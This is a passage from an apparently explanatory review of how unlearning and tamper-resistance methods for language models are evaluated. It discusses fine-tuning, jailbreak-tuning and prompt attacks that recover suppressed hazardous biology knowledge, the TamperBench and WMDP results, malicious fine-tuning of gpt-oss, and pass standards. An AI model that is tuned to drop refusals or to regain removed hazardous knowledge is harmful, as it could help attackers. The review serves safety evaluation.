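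However, the 89% figure is less informative about the worst case. The analysis gave little weight to models with low unlearning scores, so TAR, the one method that held out, hardly affected the result. Che and colleagues also describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, which would let the attacks with the largest effects dominate. Finally, the analysis covered only 11 attacks, so it cannot show how a model would respond to one that works differently.

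### Does tampering set an upper limit on what prompts can recover?

A developer with a closed model mainly wants to know what users could extract with prompts, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues suggest estimating this by fine-tuning the model. They tried two fine-tuning attacks on each of the 65 models, one with low-rank adaptation and one on all the weights. The better of the two did at least as well as the best of the five input-space attacks on 64 models.

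Che and colleagues then used an attack belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members linked to the institute had access to the attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The team compares testing models with stronger attacks than expected to engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times larger than those expected in use.

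There is a sound principle close to this claim. Let $R_{input}$ be the highest score that any prompt could reach within the budget, and $R_{tamper}$ the highest score for an attacker who may change the model as well. Someone who can change the weights can also leave them alone and type a prompt, so

$$R_{input}\le R_{tamper}.$$

But testers don't know $R_{tamper}$. The best result from the few fine-tuning attacks they run is a lower bound on it, and may be above or below $R_{input}$. If $R_{tamper}$ is 65%, for example, the fine-tuning runs might reach 40% while an undiscovered prompt reaches 55%. The comparison with buildings fails here because a heavier load puts more of the same stress on the same beams, whereas fine-tuning is a different kind of attack from prompting, and a model can resist one better than the other.

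The 64 out of 65 is therefore an empirical regularity, as Che and colleagues acknowledge with the word "empirically". It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models are mostly successive checkpoints from eight methods applied to one base model. Suppose these eight were a random sample of unlearning methods, and the pattern had held for all of them. If a share $p$ of all unlearning methods broke the pattern, the chance of seeing no exception in the sample would be $(1-p)^8$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 31%, so even a perfect record would not rule out that three in ten methods break the pattern.

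This pattern has known exceptions. On the original Llama model, the best prompt reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. Che and colleagues also repeated the comparison on nine models with different amounts of refusal training, and the only exception was a model that its developer had trained to answer everything. Neither of these two models contained suppressed knowledge that fine-tuning could restore, so the pattern may depend on suppression.

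The pattern can also fail when the prompt attack is stronger. Cascade, a commercial attack that runs over several turns of conversation, generally did better on the nine models than the tampering attacks, which used a single turn. A defence trained specifically to resist fine-tuning is another likely cause of failure, since it can lower the tester's result without making prompts less effective. A change of subject can also weaken the pattern. Che and colleagues found that, after allowing for each model's ordinary WMDP score, the results of most tampering attacks only weakly predicted scores on the institute's own biology test.

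Fine-tuning is still worth running on closed models because it takes little compute. Che and colleagues list 1 to 16 training steps for their fine-tuning attacks, compared with at least 5,120 runs of the model for GCG. A high score after fine-tuning is a sign that the model still has the knowledge and a future prompt could elicit it, though a low score does not rule out such a prompt.

### What happens when the attacks are tuned

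Che and colleagues used a fixed list of settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tune each attack to each model. Their framework, which appeared at the KDD conference in 2026, covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. It has nine attacks:

- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmful answers
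- fine-tuning on harmful answers in French
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply when the prompt contains a certain phrase or framing
- an attack on the prompt's embeddings

For every pair of model and attack, a search program ran 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of steps and other settings. The embedding attack took too much compute to tune, so it used one published setting. Hossain and colleagues then discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value, and kept the most harmful result from the rest. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answers are.

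For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of them, so a tester who used only that attack would have underestimated the risk for the other seven.

Only two of the five released defences made a visible difference. CRL, which trains the model to group harmful requests together in its activations, lowered harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers that did not give a letter as requested, but TAR still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader.

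TAR's smaller worst case is also hard to interpret because chance may have decided whether some attacks on it counted. The limit on lost ability is relative to the defended model, so an attack on TAR counted only if it lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 1.8 points. The test used 560 questions, which gives a score of 18% a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three base models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their own version of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama model's MMLU-Pro score to between 7% and 9%, about the score expected from guessing among ten options, and average harmfulness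 still reached at least 0.70.

### A defence tuned to a weak attack

Researchers designed several of these defences against a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into the data for a fine-tuning service. To test these defences fairly, Hossain and colleagues added a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They found the best settings for this attack on an undefended model, then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to withstand it. They then retuned both the weakened and the full-strength attacks on the defended models.

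Tuning lowered harmfulness under the weakened attack, from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every combination of defence and model, tuned or not.

The 0.07 is a fair result for the weaker attacker, because Hossain and colleagues retuned the weakened attack after finishing the defence. But if a suite contained only weakened attacks, Booster would rank first on Qwen3-8B and developers would have good reason to copy it. Anyone who downloaded their models could then undo the protection with ordinary fine-tuning.

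TamperBench tests refusal, and Hossain and colleagues say they did not study defences that work by keeping a model ignorant. The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, so a model that had lost its knowledge of biology might score highly by making things up. The results are good evidence about how much tuning strengthens an attack, but they can't show how often unlearned knowledge comes back.

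### Rankings change with the attack

No single unlearning method was the most robust against every attack in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025), so the choice of attacks in a suite can change which method ranks first. The study used twelve methods to unlearn WMDP biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each against two kinds of fine-tuning, either 100 steps on the forget set or 250 steps on an unrelated task, such as school mathematics or judging whether a film review is positive.

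Without added protection, methods that lower the probability of the original answers, such as NPO, generally withstood training on the forget set better than methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU. When the training used the unrelated tasks instead, the order could reverse, and RMU's multiple-choice accuracy rose less than NPO's. A firm worried about accidental recovery might therefore choose a different method than a firm worried about a deliberate attacker.

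Resistance to jailbreak prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to training on the forget set than with resistance to unrelated training. Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest that NPO and similar methods resist jailbreaks partly because they damage the model's ability to write. In a suite without a good test of written answers, that damage would look like robustness.

Quantisation gives the clearest reversal. The table shows MUSE benchmark scores for the models' knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, which they were supposed to forget, and for knowledge they were supposed to keep.

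| | Forgotten knowledge, full precision | Forgotten knowledge, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

NPO looks far better than RMU at full precision but far worse at 4 bits. RMU's low score at 4 bits isn't much of a success, because the model also lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep. On WMDP, compressing the models to 4 bits hardly changed either method's accuracy on the hazardous questions. The ranking therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the attack.

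Fan, Wang and colleagues rank the methods under each attack and average the ranks. Like any mean over attacks, an average rank can hide a complete failure. Among eleven methods, one that ranks second, second and last under three attacks has the same average rank as one that ranks fifth under all three.

### Using a suite without relying on it

Standard attack suites are the only practical way to compare many methods on equal terms. When each developer chooses the attacks, a lower score may mean only that the attack was weaker. Using a shared suite removes much of that doubt. It also helps reveal errors from careless evaluation, which accounted for many of the bad results that AutoAttack corrected.

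Tuning a suite of eight attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials per attack on each model, takes 6,720 runs. But the work is mostly automatic, whereas an adaptive attack needs an expert to study each defence. Running the suite first also saves the expert's time, because a method that one step of fine-tuning undoes doesn't need a specially designed attack. In Che and colleagues' comparison, generic attacks were enough to refute seven of the eight methods, and only TAR needed closer study.

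The risk is that a suite becomes less informative as developers use it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a method, all equally vulnerable, and the suite happens to be badly suited to one version in ten. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions defeats the suite is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

The developer will publish the version with the best score, which is the one the suite measures least accurately. This can happen even if the developer acts in good faith and never trains directly against the suite.

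Updating the suite only partly helps. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one found by automatic search, but the search used the same kinds of attack, so it could not have produced the averaging attack on k-winners-take-all.

RobustBench's second column, which lists the best result from any attack, is a better safeguard because a new adaptive attack can correct an old score at any time. A withheld attack, like the one from the UK AI Security Institute, is also useful because developers cannot tune a method to an attack they haven't seen. If a method survives both the public suite and a withheld attack, the next step is still for someone to read the paper and code and look for the reason the attacks failed.

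## What result counts as a pass?

Someone has to decide whether the score recovered by the strongest attack a tester can find is low enough to pass. Suppose the best attack on an unlearned model reaches 45% on a four-option test. Guessing would score about 25%, so some of the knowledge may have survived. But a model that scores 45% may know too little to help anyone make a weapon, and a model never trained on the forget set might score the same under the same attack.

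An absolute standard sets a fixed maximum for the recovered score. A relative standard compares the score, or the budget needed to reach it, with the result for another model. In the table, $M_u$ is the unlearned model, $M_0$ is a never-trained reference model (a comparable model trained without the forget set) and $M_s$ is a model with ordinary safety training. $R_B$ is the worst-case recovered score within budget $B$, $C(M,s)$ is the smallest budget an attack needs to bring model $M$ to score $s$, and $m$ is a margin the tester chooses in advance.

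| Standard | Type | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Absolute | $R_B(M_u)\le \text{guessing}+m$ |
| Below a dangerous level $d$ | Absolute | $R_B(M_u)< d$ |
| No better than a never-trained model | Relative | $R_b(M_u)\le R_b(M_0)+m$ for every budget $b\le B$ |
| As costly as learning afresh | Relative | $C(M_u,s)\ge C(M_0,s)$ for every score $s$ of interest |
| Better than safety training | Relative | $R_B(M_u)\le R_B(M_s)-m$ |

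Beating safety training is the least demanding of the relative standards. Under most attacks tested by Łucki and colleagues, NPO held up better than a model trained to refuse, but fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples completely undid both. Passing may be a reason to prefer unlearning to refusal training, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

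The comparison with a model never trained on the forgotten data has an exact mathematical form, called $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026), which presents a new method with this guarantee, credits the definition to Ginart and colleagues.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so repeating it gives slightly different weights each time. The definition therefore compares two distributions of models. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full training data, and $D_F$ and $D_R$ the forget and retain sets. The unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ takes the trained model and the data and produces an unlearned model. For every set $E$ of possible models, the definition requires

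$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D,D_F)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_R)\in E]+\delta,$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_R)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D,D_F)\in E]+\delta.$$

$E$ might contain all the models that give a certain woman's phone number when asked. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$. If 1% of retrained models have some property, at most about 1.2% of unlearned models can have it. If practically no retrained model gives the phone number, at most about 0.1% of unlearned models can give it, which is the allowance $\delta$. When both numbers are zero, the distributions are identical, which *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) calls exact unlearning.

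The second inequality rules out unlearning that makes the deletion too obvious. Suppose 90% of retrained models make a sensible guess about the woman, while the unlearned models always answer with gibberish. The gibberish shows that somebody asked for her number to be deleted, without revealing anything about the number itself. The unlearned models fail the inequality unless $\delta$ is at least 0.9.

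A guarantee of this kind covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proves that it limits how well any adversary can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If the adversary receives one model, equally likely to be of either kind, and $\delta=0$, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

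This is 52.5% for $\varepsilon=0.1$, barely better than chance, but 99.3% for $\varepsilon=5$, so a guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$ provides very little protection.

The guarantee also holds after an attack, because prompting or fine-tuning starts from the weights, and nearly indistinguishable weights lead to nearly indistinguishable results. For an attack $a$ and a score between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{score}(a(M_u))]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{score}(a(M_0))]+\delta.$$

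With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, an attack that brings retrained models to 40% on average can bring unlearned ones to at most 44.3%. This is the kind of upper limit that testing alone can't provide. (It does not cover an attacker who also has the original model, because that model and the unlearned one come from the same training run.)

### Why the definition rarely applies to language models

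Proving the guarantee is the first obstacle. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the only known way to achieve exact unlearning for non-convex models, such as neural networks, is to retrain at least part of the model from scratch. The usual proofs of approximate guarantees need calculations too large for a model with billions of weights.

Measuring it instead would require many retrained models, since the definition is about distributions. At the prices assumed earlier, one pretraining run for the small models in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $47,000, so 100 runs would cost $4.7 million. Even 100 runs would be too few to check a $\delta$ of 0.001, because a property that appears in none of 100 models could still have a true frequency of 3%.

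The definition also concerns data rather than knowledge, which is what people who worry about weapons care about. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that the classic definition is better called "untraining". If a retrained model gets some forget-set examples right by generalising from other data, then under the definition a correctly unlearned model should get them right too. To make the retrained model ignorant of a hazardous subject, a developer would first have to find every document that teaches it.

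Liu and colleagues' standard for ECO is a weaker version because it compares only the models' outputs. Łucki and colleagues object that a language model can store knowledge that its ordinary outputs do not show. They want a definition that considers either the model's internals or an adversary.

### Reading two recovery curves

A tester can approximate the relative standard by training one reference model without the forget set, then attacking it and the unlearned model in the same way. The figures below are invented. Both models start near chance on a four-option test, and the attacker fine-tunes both on the same biology papers. Each figure is the best score reached so far.

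| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model | Never-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 0 |
| 50 | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 500 | 58% | 40% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 46% | 14 |
| 2,000 | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| 5,000 | 62% | 56% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 60% | 3 |

Reading across a row gives the gap at equal budget. At 100 steps, it is 20 points. Finding the same score in both columns gives the ratio of budgets at equal score:

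$$\frac{C(M_0,50\%)}{C(M_u,50\%)}=\frac{2{,}000}{100}=20.$$

At 60% the ratio is $10{,}000/1{,}000=10$. If unlearning had removed everything that the forget set taught, both ratios would be about 1.

The reference model also helps interpret attacks that teach the answers. Both models learn from the same papers, so new learning alone should raise both scores by similar amounts. The unlearned model's extra 20 points at 100 steps probably come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

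A relative standard has to hold at every budget up to the limit, because the gap closes at large budgets as the never-trained model eventually learns the subject too. A tester who looked only at the first and last rows would find gaps of 0 and 3 points and might conclude that the method works.

The same table shows how the two standards can disagree. Suppose experts judge that a score of 55% is dangerous, and the attacker can run 100 steps. The unlearned model reaches 50%, so it passes the absolute standard, but it fails the relative one because it is 20 points above the reference. If the attacker can run 5,000 steps, a perfectly unlearned model, whose scores match the never-trained column exactly, would pass the relative standard but fail the absolute one, because it would reach 56%.

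Comparing an unlearned model's score with a reference model's requires care. Each score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one. If the tester tunes the attack on the unlearned model and reuses the settings on the reference, the reference's score may be too low and the gap too large. A developer could make the opposite mistake by attacking the reference harder, which may make the gap too small. Testers therefore need to tune the attack separately for each model.

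With 1,273 questions, the final gap of 3 points has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the true gap could be zero or more than 6 points. It is sounder to require that the whole confidence interval lie below the chosen margin than to pass a method merely because its gap is not statistically significant. The second rule would make small tests the easiest to pass, since a gap of 13 points would not be significant with only 100 questions.

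### A test without a reference model

Łucki and colleagues' criterion saves the compute of training a reference model. An unlearning method fails if a single attack recovers significant accuracy, provided that any training data the attack uses has little or no mutual information with the removed knowledge. This restriction makes a reference model unnecessary because an attack that supplies no information about the answers should give almost no gain to a model that never held the knowledge. A large gain therefore points to knowledge that was already there.

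The criterion can show a failure but can't establish a pass, and it leaves three matters open.

- It gives no number for "significant". On 1,273 four-option questions, a score of 28% is significantly above guessing in the statistical sense, but it is unlikely to help an attacker. This hardly affects the verdict on RMU, whose accuracy rose by more than 30 points, but it could decide a closer case.
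- The restriction on information applies to training data but not to prompts. Read literally, the criterion would fail a model that never saw the forget set if someone pasted the relevant paper into the prompt and the model then answered correctly. Łucki and colleagues' own prefix attack avoids this problem by using the same short string for every question. The restriction should apply to every attack.
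- Nobody can easily compute the mutual information between a collection of text and a subject. Łucki and colleagues relied on the text being about something else, such as general biology or Wikipedia articles. Deeb and Roger's protocol, with its unrelated facts, is stricter.

The criterion does not cover fine-tuning on the forget set. Łucki and colleagues accept that any model can relearn a subject, but say their unlearned models relearned it disproportionately fast. This is hard to dispute when the fine-tuning used only five examples. To judge a longer attack, a tester would need to know how fast a model never trained on the subject learns it, and Łucki and colleagues had no such model for comparison.

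### How models that never learned the subject behaved

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered text. They also trained a model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text, then treated it with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge (RR in Che and colleagues' comparison). The filtered models can therefore serve as approximate never-trained references for the circuit-broken ones.

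The filtered models are imperfect references. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It caught 98% of hazardous papers in a test, so a few probably remained in the training data. About half the documents it flagged in the tests were harmless, so the filtered models' training data also lacked some ordinary biology. That may make them slower to learn the hazardous material than a model that lacked only that material.

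Circuit breaking clearly failed the comparison. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers for the full 10,000 steps of the attack, more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change how much the filtered models knew. This supports the assumption behind Łucki and colleagues' criterion, that unrelated training does not help a model that never had the knowledge.

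O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious about the absolute result. They note that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run several thousand more with little extra effort. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But they do not know how hard it would be for an attacker to collect data on genuinely dangerous subjects. So even a model that never learned the subject, which is the best result unlearning could aim for, might not be safe to release.

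### Ignorant models score above 25%

The same experiments show a problem with requiring a score near chance. Many WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models each scored at least 50% when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly as shortcut questions and called the other 868 robust.

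They also tried a format that never shows the model the four options together. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one. The table gives scores before any attack.

| | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
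| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models score about 40% on the ordinary test, even though the filters removed nearly all the hazardous material. When shortcuts are unavailable, they score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues also checked that the filtered models were not simply unused to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice with that format raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each.

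An unlearned model that scores 26% on the ordinary test may therefore score lower than an ignorant model would. RMU scored 29.9% in Łucki and colleagues' tests, on a different base model. This low score may mean that RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the options, which fits the garbled answers RMU models give on the subject. Circuit breaking also scored slightly lower than filtering on the robust questions before any attack. A pass mark of 25% on the ordinary test can thus favour methods that disrupt the model's reasoning over methods that leave it ignorant.

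Shortcuts can also mislead a tester who applies Łucki and colleagues' criterion. An attack that perturbed the filtered models' activations, without changing any weights, was surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice format but did not work when the options were scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. A tester who used only the ordinary format might have counted the attack's success as recovered knowledge.

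### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A model can answer a question about a subject it never learned if the prompt includes the right passage. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all performed well.

Filtered models with circuit breaking added had trouble answering even when given an abstract that contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with providing the abstract.

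A filtered model can pass the relative standard even if it can use information in documents it is given, since a model never trained on that information can do the same. It might fail an absolute standard if the attacker can supply the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right when one abstract answers the question, but less convincing when a project requires combining many papers, because a capable model could save a beginner a great deal of work.

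### A danger threshold and a comparison with rivals

OpenAI used both an absolute and a relative standard when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had trained the models to refuse harmful requests and had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in pretraining, but it did not claim to have unlearned anything. For the absolute standard, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach a level of danger that OpenAI calls High. For the relative standard, it covers whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

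In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 10,000 times the estimated $100 cost of one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained one version on biology with web browser access, and another on computer security challenges.

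For biology, High means that a model gives beginners meaningful help they would not otherwise have in creating known biological threats. No benchmark score corresponds directly to this definition. Wallace and colleagues used another OpenAI model, o3, as a reference point because OpenAI had already judged it below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests, and o3 matched or beat it on every security test. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

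For the relative question, Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, though often by a small margin. On the outside tests, it scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing. On most tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that had not received the extra training. The researchers judged the added risk to be small.

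The comparison was strict in one respect, because only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning. An attacker could have trained the rival models too, so their true worst-case scores were probably higher and the gap smaller. The absolute test, however, may have been too lenient. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they may not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do, since their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered from pretraining. A better attack might have brought gpt-oss above o3.

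The absolute test also relied on comparisons. It compared gpt-oss with o3, so any mistake in OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. The definition of High compares what a beginner can do with the model and without it. A danger threshold still differs from the other standards in the table because it is about harm, not how the model acquired its abilities.

Comparing a model only with its rivals also lets risk build up over successive releases. Suppose the dangerous level is 70%, the best open model scores 55%, and each new release may exceed the best existing one by 3 points. The sixth release could then score 73% and still pass. Wallace and colleagues point out this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

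### Which standard suits which purpose?

The main argument for an absolute standard is that a capability is equally useful to an attacker whether it survived unlearning or was added later by fine-tuning. The main objection is that the standard may be impossible for any unlearning method to meet. An attacker who has the weights and public papers on a subject can teach it even to a model that was never trained on it. Some developers have tried, with methods such as TAR, to make models harder to teach than one that was never trained on the subject, but independent tests have not supported the strongest claims for these methods.

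This objection is decisive only when the attacker's budget is unlimited. A model can pass an absolute standard against a particular attacker, and OpenAI judged that gpt-oss did so against one with a generous budget. But passing may become harder as models improve, because a more capable model may need less specialised knowledge to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High capability threshold.

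A relative standard can always be met in principle, since a model retrained without the data passes by definition. It also separates what unlearning achieved from what an attacker taught the model later. But a model can pass and still be dangerous. Barez and colleagues describe the risk that a model rebuilds a capability from harmless knowledge. This risk also applies to a reference model that never saw the data, so the unlearned model could match the reference while both are unsafe.

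For privacy, the relative standard is better. A person who asks a company to delete their records wants the model to behave as if it had never seen them, and comparing it with a retrained model tests this. If the model can guess someone's religion from their surname, a retrained model could make the same guess, so the guess does not show that the company kept the record. For something nobody could guess, such as a phone number, the retrained model's score is practically zero and the two kinds of standard give the same result.

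The comparison still has to cover each person separately. If the same address also appears on a web page in the retain set, a retrained model may still contain it, so the developer has to add that page to the forget set. Every standard also leaves a mismatch with the law. Barez and colleagues note that legal rules treat deletion as something that either has or hasn't happened, while tests of a model can give only probabilities.

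For hazardous capabilities, the pass standard should be absolute: a stated attacker with a realistic budget can't raise the model's capability to a dangerous level. Comparing the model with one never trained on the forget set is still useful for deciding what to do after a failure. If the unlearned model regains the capability much faster than the reference model learns it, the knowledge is probably still in the weights and a better unlearning method could help. If both reach the dangerous level at the same rate, more thorough unlearning of the same data won't help, and the developer has to remove more than the forget set covers or keep the weights private.

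## How well have competitions and benchmarks tested unlearning?

Checking $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning by experiment takes hundreds of unlearned and retrained models, which few research teams have the computing power to train for every new method. A competition reduces this work because the organisers train the retrained models once and score every entry against them. They can also hide the test from the people who design the methods. Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023) gave another reason for holding one: researchers used such different metrics that nobody could compare their methods directly.

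### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

The NeurIPS unlearning challenge ran from September to November 2023 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues organised it and published their analysis in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* They trained an image classifier to guess which of ten age groups a person belongs to from a photo of their face. In the scenario, people whose photos made up about 2% of the training data then asked for their data to be deleted.

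In all, 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. Each submission was a piece of code, and its authors never saw the photos or the models it would run on. The code had to unlearn 512 times within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. The organisers estimated forgetting as follows:

1. Train 512 models without the forget set, and run the submitted code 512 times on the original model to get 512 unlearned models.
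2. Show one forget-set photo to all 1,024 models and record how confident each is in the correct age group.
3. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones by this number. Each rule uses one threshold or a pair of thresholds.
4. Turn each rule's error rates into an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and keep the largest.
5. Repeat for every photo in the forget set, give each photo points for a low $\varepsilon$, and average the points.

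If FPR is the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR is the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

When $\delta$ is negligible, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions gives $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and one that is wrong 1% of the time gives about 4.6. The final score multiplies the average points by two ratios that compare the unlearned models' accuracy with the retrained models' accuracy, one on the retain set and the other on new photos.

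This attacker's strength is that they can compare hundreds of models of both kinds and fit a separate rule to every entry and every photo. But they see only one number per photo, and they cannot combine photos, read the weights or train the model further. They also never study how the entry works. An entry could in principle correct that one number and leave other traces of the photo in the model.

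### The leading entries and the worst-protected people

Most entries first damaged the model to erase the forget set and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Team Seif added random noise to many of the weights before retraining, while team Sebastian reset the smallest 99% of the weights in most layers. Sebastian's method had the best forgetting score of the methods the organisers analysed, but also the largest penalty for lost accuracy. Several of the top entries beat methods from the research literature, even after the organisers tuned those methods to the competition's score.

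Some of that advantage was specific to the contest. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some of the top entries still beat the older methods after light tuning, but others did not. Seif's code contained a setting based on the number and frequency of the age groups, so the organisers had to remove that setting before using the method on the new data.

The scoring also averaged over people. A photo's points halve with each additional 0.5 of $\varepsilon$, so the worst-protected photos add almost nothing to the score, and exposing them further barely lowers it. A hypothetical entry with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 for every photo would earn a quarter of the maximum score. An entry with an $\varepsilon$ near zero for 30% of photos and 6 for the rest would score higher, at about 30% of the maximum, although an attacker could identify the other 70% of photos as unlearned almost without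 error.

Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring entries by their worst photo but decided against it because it seemed too pessimistic and many methods looked alike in the worst case. The Machine Unlearning Challenge's *Machine Unlearning Metric*, the technical document for entrants, accordingly calls its notion of unlearning "formal but non-worst case". The later analysis found differences that the average hid. A method called Forget left very few photos with an $\varepsilon$ above 4, while other top methods left more. Some photos had an $\varepsilon$ close to the highest measurable value under all twelve methods compared. These differences may matter more than the ranking to someone who asks for deletion.

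To save compute, the organisers started all 512 unlearning runs from the same original model. The retrained models varied because each came from a separate training run, but a method with little randomness would produce 512 similar models from the same starting point. The later analysis found that this set-up underestimated the method from the team Fanchuan, which added no explicit noise. Hypothetically, an entrant might therefore have gained points by adding noise that made the unlearned models more varied without removing any more information. Several entries did add noise, but that noise may well have helped remove information.

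### What a population average misses

The competition fitted a separate attack to each photo, whereas most unlearning papers had used one attack for all examples. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a model unlearned a given example or never saw it.

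An attack that applies the same confidence threshold to every example is weak. Suppose models that never saw an easy photo have 95% confidence in its label, and models that unlearned it have 99%. For a hard photo, the figures are 30% and 50%. No single threshold gets more than three of these four cases right, but an attacker who uses 97% for the easy photo and 40% for the hard one gets all four.

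The per-example attack, U-LiRA, needs many practice models. For each image, the attacker collects models that unlearned it and models that never saw it, then fits a bell curve to the confidence scores in each group. The attacker predicts that the target model unlearned the image if the target's score on that image fits the first group's curve better. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half used for practice and half as targets.

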